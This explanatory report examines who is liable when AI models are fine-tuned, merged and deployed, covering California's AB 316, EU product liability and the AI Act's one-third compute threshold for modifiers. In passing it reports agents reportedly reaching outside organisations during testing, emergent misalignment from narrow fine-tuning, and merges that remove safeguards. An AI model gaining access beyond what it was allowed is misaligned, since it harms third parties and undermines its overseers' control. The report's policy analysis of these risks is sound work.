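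Since 1 January 2026, under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved the change, *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in October 2025. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature gives the example of a system that misdiagnoses a patient and whose makers then claim they are not responsible because it acted independently. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

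This law covers all four makers in the hypothetical chain, including the Merger, which only modified a model. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The Deployer can therefore still blame the Tuner, though it can no longer blame the model itself. It can also argue that it could not have foreseen the model's advice, which comes close to the argument that the law forbids.

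European politicians disagree about legal claims that the product rules don't cover. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people obtain compensation when AI harms them. It was officially withdrawn in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. The disagreement resurfaced in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the withdrawal on reluctant national governments and said that existing laws already covered some of the same issues.

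Socialist and Green members want a new liability law. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI companies with the maker of a phone charger that explodes, whom everyone would expect to pay. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the Union a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Italian Socialist Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the act, points out that its fines can punish a company without compensating anyone. The division does not follow party lines exactly. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* describes a joint letter in which Benifei and Voss, a German centre-right member, ask the Commission to revive the directive.

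Van Sparrentak also wants the law to cover the testing and development of AI. The product rules apply only once a product is on the market or in use, so they would not help a business harmed by an AI agent that escaped during a test. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission is looking into incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly gained access to outside organisations during testing. The job applicant needs a new law more than the user of the companion app does, because the applicant still has to prove fault and causation without the help that product claimants get.

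Courts have so far offered only limited guidance. The High Court in London rejected a claim by the photo agency Getty Images that Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, had infringed copyright in the UK. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the point to the Court of Appeal. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the European Union's highest court thinks Google could be liable for answers from its Gemini models that infringe copyright, though the adviser's opinion does not bind the judges. American courts have begun to hear suits over suicides that chatbots allegedly caused, and Ramakrishnan lists several against OpenAI and Character Technologies. The London and European cases concern copyright and a model's original developer, so they offer little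 guidance on how to divide liability for a physical injury among people who changed a model.

### Which maker the law should hold liable

Leyi Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model. In Zhang's view, it reconfigures the model's capabilities, changing what the model will do and which risks it carries, so a tuner should have liability of its own. The proposal has five elements:

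- Liability follows the ability to control a capability.
- The tuner's duty of care lasts throughout the process of fine-tuning and adjusts to it.
- Liability for training data is a separate matter.
- A tuner answers for new capabilities that were objectively foreseeable, whatever it actually foresaw.
- Tuners must disclose risks and keep records.

Zhang believes the AI Act has begun to move in this direction with its rules on substantial modification, while China's rules on generative AI provide a foundation but no specific way to attribute liability to tuners.

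The experiments on emergent misalignment support much of this, since fine-tuning on a few thousand examples about one subject can change a model's behaviour on many others. They also complicate Zhang's claim that fine-tuning does more than bring out existing capabilities, because a tuner could cite the persona-subspace experiments and say that it had only released something the Developer left in the model. That is a reason not to assume that tuners' liability replaces the Developer's, though it is no objection to making tuners liable. The duty to keep records would still help, because the hypothetical Deployer could then have learned of the Tuner's model.

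The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states, covers AI models that can perform cognitive tasks in at least two areas and that could cause death or serious harm if they operated without meaningful human control. The developer of such a model would be treated as its manufacturer unless it proved that someone else had altered the model in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this alteration was the proximate cause of the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count as such an alteration, nor would any change that the developer should have known its release would make possible.

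If the Developer's model were powerful enough to fall under the bill, the Developer would struggle to use the exception. It published the weights and warned that changes might weaken the safeguards, which is good evidence that it foresaw such changes. Under the European directive, the same fine-tuning could make the Tuner the manufacturer. The model bill would not make the Developer automatically liable, because the user would still have to show that the model was defective and that the Developer's conduct was a proximate cause. But a court could consider whether the Developer had tested how easily fine-tuning removes the safeguards.

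The bill would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, each to the extent that its conduct was a proximate cause. To divide the cost among them, courts would consider each one's causal contribution, its role in the defect, its access to information about the risks and how close its actions were to the harm. Distributors include businesses that host models or fine-tune them for resale, so a model-sharing site might also have to pay. The institute's main justification is that developers control the design choices and test results, yet use contracts to shift liability to customers who cannot fix the underlying model. This justification fits a company that sells access to a closed model better than one that publishes its weights, because customers can change a great deal in a model whose weights they have. The bill would also void clauses that require customers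 to cover the developer's liability.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability as the main basis for claims about the most advanced models. Many of these models' benefits go to people who never pay the developer. For example, a hospital that adapts an open model may help thousands of patients without paying the developer. A developer that must pay for every harm but earns only part of the benefit may decide not to release a useful model. Under negligence, a court can take those benefits into account when deciding whether the developer's precautions were reasonable.

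The drawback is that the user must prove what the developer did wrong. When a model clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safe performance, Ramakrishnan would therefore let the case go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A model that tells a heart patient to stop taking a medicine might meet that test.

Ramakrishnan still considers liability after the event inadequate and in some respects perverse. Society depends on developers to discover the risks of their own models, but a developer that investigates a risk creates evidence that claimants can use against it. Suppose the Developer fine-tunes a copy of its model on faulty answers, as a conscientious developer should, and finds that the safeguards collapse. If it publishes the model anyway, the test report becomes the user's best evidence, which would not exist if the Developer had never run the test.

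Strict liability does not remove this problem, because the same report could help to prove a defect. The institute's bill reduces the problem by letting courts consider poor testing and draw conclusions against developers who do not produce the required records. Still, a court can usually judge only whether a developer looked for known risks, which does little to protect against new ones. Ramakrishnan concludes that government institutions or neutral outside experts need the power to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt.

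### Paying for others and being to blame

Legal liability and moral blame can differ. The careful Deployer has to pay although it did nothing wrong, while a reckless hobbyist may owe nothing under the directive. If two tuners are equally careless, only the one whose model injures somebody faces a claim, because compensation depends on loss. The amount a maker pays is therefore a poor measure of its guilt.

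Joint and several liability widens the difference, because one maker may have to pay for others' faults as well as its own. The argument in its favour runs as follows:

1. The user did nothing wrong and has lost €30,000.
2. If the Tuner and the Merger cannot pay, their shares must fall either on the user or on the Deployer.
3. The Deployer's own defective product helped to cause the injury.
4. So the Deployer should bear those shares.

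Without the third step, the argument would justify taking money from any rich company that was somehow involved. A Developer that published a sound model has no liability of its own to extend to the others' shares. The step is also stronger when the Deployer was careless than when it took every precaution, because in the careful chain the choice is between two innocent parties. The Deployer can still reasonably be asked to pay, since it earns money from the app and can insure against accidents, but these reasons concern who can best bear a loss, not who did wrong.

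The Deployer also has more influence than the user over whether it gets its money back from suppliers. It can choose suppliers it can identify, ask whether they have insurance, and refuse a merged model with an incomplete list of parent models. Joint liability gives it a reason to take these precautions. That reason is weaker when its suppliers are hobbyists who owe nothing, although the Deployer can still decline to build on their models.

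The second step is the weakest, because the user and the Deployer are not the only people who could pay. Article 8(5) of the directive allows governments to set up compensation schemes, preferably not publicly funded, for victims who cannot recover their losses because nobody is liable or the liable makers are insolvent. A scheme funded by all commercial makers of AI products could pay the Tuner's and the Merger's shares, and the Deployer would pay only its €6,500. The user's claim to full compensation is therefore a good reason to make sure that somebody pays, but it justifies charging one maker the whole sum only while no such scheme exists, or as a way to pay the user quickly and settle the makers' shares later.

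If every maker paid the same contribution to such a scheme, careful companies would subsidise careless ones, and the Deployer would have less reason to check what it builds on. Contributions that rise with a company's record of harm would preserve some of the Deployer's incentive to check, but new companies have no record, and an anonymous Merger would pay nothing.

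## Rules that decide when a modifier becomes a provider

Liability law settles who pays after someone is harmed, but regulation can impose duties earlier, such as testing a model or describing it to the people who will build on it. A regulator can fine a company that neglects these duties even if nobody is harmed. Lawmakers must therefore decide in advance which duties each of a model's makers has. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives most duties to the "provider", so anyone who modifies someone else's model needs to know when that makes them a provider.

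Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" only uses a system in its professional work, as a hospital or a bank might. Despite its name, the Deployer in the invented chain counts as the provider of an AI system, because it offers the companion app to the public. The Act also has different rules for modifying systems, which are finished applications, and for modifying the general-purpose models inside them.

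### Taking over a high-risk system

The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assists in robotic surgery. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products.

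The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the rules for third parties as the Digital Omnibus amended them in July 2026. An importer, a customer or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system by doing one of three things:

1. Putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
2. Substantially modifying such a system, if it remains high-risk.
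3. Changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Changing the purpose requires no technical work. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and has it rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without altering the model at all. (The centre's members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series of papers.)

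When someone takes over in one of these ways, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system. It must still cooperate with the new provider, and the 2026 amendment specifies that this includes giving it technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

The original provider does not have to cooperate if it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. Read literally, the exception cancels the whole paragraph, including the original provider's release from provider status, but its closing words suggest that it cancels only the duty to cooperate.

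Companies have a second reason to rule out high-risk uses. Mayer Brown reports that, under draft guidance the Commission published in May 2026, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without excluding such uses. A company can exclude them in one sentence. Anyone who ignores the exclusion takes on all the provider's duties without any right to the information needed to carry them out. That is fair to a supplier who never wanted its product used in recruitment, and a recruiter can look for a supplier that allows this use. But if every large supplier excludes high-risk uses, the duty to share known failures will rarely apply.

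Whether a technical change is "substantial" depends largely on the first conformity assessment, because changes the provider planned for and assessed at that stage do not count. In one of Schnurr's cases, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then feeds in performance reviews to pick employees for promotion, and adds a tool that analyses video recordings. This is probably a substantial modification. Schnurr finds it harder to classify routine retraining on the latest twelve months of applications, or a change to the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page, though either could change the results for some groups.

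Another of Schnurr's cases resembles a model chain. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One vendor updates a program that estimates how risky an operation will be, and a second program uses those estimates to decide when to raise an alarm about a patient on the ward. The update may make the alarms less reliable and so change the hospital's risk, even though it was within the first vendor's approved plan, nobody changed the alarm program, and no single change is substantial.

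Article 25 barely applies to the invented chain. A companion app is not among the listed high-risk uses, and the Tuner and the Merger publish models, not finished systems. The article could matter to them if a company later built their work into a high-risk system, because that company and its suppliers must have a written agreement on what information and help the suppliers will provide. People who publish free, open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a developer could make such an agreement with strangers who download a file, unless the file's licence counts as one.

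### A third of the original training

The Act's preamble recognises that people can fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new model, but the Act does not specify how much change this requires. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines also give an indicator that is easier to check: whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

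The guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm, and its provider must also evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

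Take a model whose training used 10²⁵ operations. The threshold for a modifier is

10²⁵ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model has 100 billion weights, each token takes 6 × 10¹¹ operations, so the Developer trained it on about 17 trillion tokens. To become a provider, the Tuner would have to train on more than about 5.6 trillion. If it trains on 6,000 health answers of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times, it trains on 9 million tokens.

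| Step | Operations | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's training | 10²⁵ | 100% |
| Threshold for becoming a provider | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| Tuner's fine-tuning | 5.4 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00005% |
| Merger's averaging | 2 × 10¹¹, none of it training | Practically 0 |

The Tuner's compute is about 1/600,000 of the threshold. The longest family trees on Hugging Face contain about 40 generations, and even 40 similar fine-tunes in a row would use only about 0.002% of the original training compute.

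Modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute use a substitute threshold. It is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. The lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10²² operations, is still some 6,000 times what the Tuner used.

The annex creates some doubt about mergers, because a provider calculating the total computing behind a model with systemic risk must include the training of any weights it merged. If the Merger had to count all the training behind the role-play model as part of its modification, it would immediately pass the threshold. That reading seems wrong because it would count the shared base model's training twice, but the guidelines do not rule it out.

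A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification. They must document what they changed, publish a summary of the new training data and adopt a copyright policy for those data. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the modified one is presumed under the guidelines to pose it too, and the modifier also takes on the duties for models with systemic risk.

### Applying the threshold to the chain

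If the Developer's model is below the systemic-risk level, the four makers have these duties under the Act and the guidelines:

| Maker | Position | Main duties before anyone gets hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data; also document the model, unless its licence is genuinely open |
| Tuner | Not a provider | None of these |
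| Merger | Not a provider | None of these |
| Deployer | Provider of a system that is probably not high-risk | Make sure users know they are talking to an AI |

These rules don't require anyone in the chain to check the health answers. The threshold leaves out the two makers whose changes led to the dangerous answers, because the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. A small fine-tune can cause emergent misalignment, and a merge can remove a safeguard without any training. The threshold can also apply to a harmless change. For example, a company becomes a provider if it teaches a model Finnish with excellent data, using 40% as much computing as the original training.

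The written test is broader than the one-third threshold, which the guidelines call only "indicative", so a regulator could in principle decide that a small fine-tune significantly changed a model's capabilities. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass the one-third mark, which treats the threshold almost as the rule itself. A later set of answers seems more flexible. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that duties may depend on how much the model was modified and who has operational control over the result.

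The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that when a modification stays below the threshold, it is unclear who, if anyone, must update the model's documentation, though the implication is that the original provider remains responsible. Modifiers have no duty to tell the provider what they changed, so Orrick advises providers to demand reports, audit rights and compensation for fines in their contracts.

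That advice suits a company with paying customers. A Developer that publishes its weights has no list of modifiers to contact. If it restricts modification too much, its licence no longer counts as open under the Act. The Commission accepts licence terms that reasonably restrict dangerous uses, but Orrick notes that the Commission has not defined which terms qualify.

Orrick, relying on the Commission's general guide to product rules, also suggests that a modifier becomes the provider if it releases the model under its own name. Almost everyone who publishes a derivative model does so under their own name, so the threshold would then exclude very few of them. The guidelines' statement that a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant is evidence against Orrick's reading.

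### The case for a simple threshold

The main argument for the rule is that makers can apply it themselves. The Tuner knows how many tokens it used and needs only a rough figure for the original, so it can work out its position in minutes, without a lawyer. A regulator can check the answer too, which matters because people publish so many models. The rule also measures the change relative to the original model. A fixed number of operations would be harsher on people who modify large models, because the same data take more computing on a larger model.

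The Commission also expects that a modification this large will involve a lot of new data and noticeably change the model, in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. These are reasons for a high threshold, but not for choosing one third over, say, one tenth. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describe it as mainly forward-looking.

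The FAQ adds that most developers can build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". A hobbyist who counts as a provider could still face a considerable burden. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider outside the Union may also have to appoint a representative inside it. A student who fine-tunes a model over a weekend would probably not publish it if that meant becoming a provider.

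But the Commission's point about low cost also supports a wider rule. If most modifiers who became providers had to describe only their own changes, many more modifiers could comply. If the Tuner had published a short summary saying it had trained on health answers, the Deployer would have had a reason to ask its app about medicines, even though the summary would not have revealed which answers were wrong. Lawmakers could require such a summary from every modifier who offers a model commercially, without the representative and the large fines. Enforcement would still be difficult, because derivative models already lack much of the documentation that people are supposed to pass on under existing licences.

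### Tests that look at risk

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a computing threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured check of whether a change introduces new risks or makes existing ones worse. Their method, borrowed from industrial safety, ranks possible failures by how severe they are, how often they occur and how hard they are to notice. The heart-medicine advice would rank high on all three, because it can put someone in hospital, it is common in the finished app, and the user has no way to recognise it as wrong. The scan could therefore bring the Tuner within the rules, if a serious new risk is enough even when the computing threshold is not met.

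This approach would create uncertainty, because every modifier would have to carry out some kind of scan to learn whether the rules apply, and two honest people could reach different conclusions. Hacker and Holweg propose simpler procedures for small firms, which would still be liable for harm. They also want the AI Act and product liability law to share one definition of substantial modification, so that a new provider is always a new manufacturer. At present the Tuner could be a manufacturer without being a provider, because the Commission's guidelines do not apply to liability.

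Hacker and Holweg would also divide the testing, with the original developer testing the base model on standard benchmarks and the modifier testing the changed model in the setting where people will use it. If the developer keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can put the same question to both versions. When the base model answers well, they consider it reasonable to attribute the fault to the modification.

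This comparison is useful, but it can understate a developer's responsibility because it would not reveal that a base model is unusually easy to damage. Joint testing would work better if the developer also fine-tuned a copy of the base model as part of it.

Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) starts from four principles for allocating duties: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. In the invented chain, control and foreseeability point to the Tuner for the health data and to the Deployer for the missing filter. Benefit points to the Deployer if the app earns money, and capability may point to the Developer, which probably has the most expertise. Because the principles point to different makers, they are better for deciding what each maker should do than for deciding whether someone is a provider, which is a yes-or-no question.

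Teichmann suggests that guidance on when a modifier becomes a provider should consider how far the modifier altered the model's behaviour, or whether it repurposed the model for a high-risk use. A test of behaviour would catch a tiny fine-tune that causes emergent misalignment. But someone would have to choose the test questions, and fine-tuned models that look identical on one set can differ sharply on another.

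One existing rule applies regardless of how much computing a modifier uses. The Digital Omnibus bans AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such material. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers a modifier who strips the safeguards from an image generator and sells it as an app, although it is less clear whether a file of weights counts as a system. Bans of this kind work when lawmakers can name the harm beforehand, which they could not easily do for every bad answer a health model might give.

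### Regulating the modifiers or the original developers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three broad policies for risks that modifiers create. It focuses mainly on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are much more serious than a wrong answer about tablets.

Governments could regulate modifiers directly, for example by making them test for dangerous new abilities and report incidents. This puts the duty on the person who makes the change, but modifiers are numerous and varied, and some know too little about the underlying model to find its risks. Williams and colleagues would therefore limit such rules to modifiers who can raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

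Governments could instead require the original developers to guard against risky modifications, by building in safeguards or limiting what others may change. Regulators would then deal with a few well-resourced companies. But those companies cannot predict every modification and may become too restrictive, and regulators would have nobody to act against when the safeguards fail. A developer of open-weight models can limit changes mostly by making the models harder to retrain or by not publishing them. Better pretraining may not be enough either, since it did not prevent emergent misalignment in tests by Tice and colleagues.

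A government could also issue voluntary guidance or clarify how existing liability law applies to modifiers, without passing new rules for them. Williams and colleagues doubt this would be enough. They recommend that governments publish guidance now, address modification risks in any rules for original developers, and prepare narrow duties for modifiers in case the other measures fail. Keeping duties on the original developers also reduces the risk that they will do less because modifiers have to do more.

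For the invented chain, this programme would mainly produce a guidance document that the Tuner might not read. It leaves ordinary harms from small modifications to liability law. That may be sensible if courts can deal with them, but they often cannot when the modifier is a hobbyist nobody can identify.

### What open-source developers won in California

Rules written for one company with full control of its product can fit collaborative software badly. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) gives an example from outside AI. A 2025 California law requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age at account setup and pass an age range on to apps. Apple or Microsoft can do this, but volunteers who maintain a version of Linux may have no user accounts at all. The law also seemed to cover people who had only contributed code to somebody else's system.

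After open-source groups objected, legislators revised the rules in a 2026 bill. The new text covers complete consumer applications and operating systems but not their components. It also excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach.

Slater concludes that duties should follow a person's actual knowledge and control, without a blanket exemption for open projects. The two parts of the Californian solution lead to different results for model makers. A licence exemption would release the Developer, the Tuner and the Merger, because all of them could publish on open terms. Under a test of knowledge and control, the Developer would not have to watch over strangers' apps, but the Tuner would still have to check its own training data. The licence exemption makes sense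 for age checks because a volunteer project often has no accounts through which to ask anyone's age, but the Tuner had no comparable difficulty testing its own model.

Lawmakers should also examine claims that a rule is incompatible with open licences. In a template letter to Californian senators, the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, accuses companies of "purposely misunderstanding" such licences to oppose the state's AI Transparency Act. It says that the disputed provisions do not contradict the licences, and that none of those companies currently releases a complete generative AI system under an open-source licence.

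### Guidance still to come

The European Commission planned to explain much of this in 2026. Its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain, which would interpret Article 25, and on substantial modification, the requirements for high-risk systems, and the duties of their providers and deployers. In June, Schnurr still described the guidelines on the value chain and on substantial modification as forthcoming. By the end of July, the Commission had published final guidelines on transparency and draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems.

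Schnurr identifies two problems those guidelines will have to address. General-purpose systems have no first conformity assessment, so there is no baseline for judging whether a change is substantial. Their purpose can also change without anyone deciding to change it. If HR staff use a general chat assistant to compare candidates' CVs, it is unclear whether their employer has become the provider of a high-risk system. A low threshold for becoming a provider would include many ordinary employers. An AI agent with access to a company's files might also start doing high-risk work that no one assigned.

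The one-third rule may change too. The guidelines do not bind courts, the Commission can amend or withdraw them, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to review the compute threshold that year. If that review changed the 10²⁵ threshold, it would also change the substitute figure for people who modify the most powerful models without knowing how much compute was used to train them.
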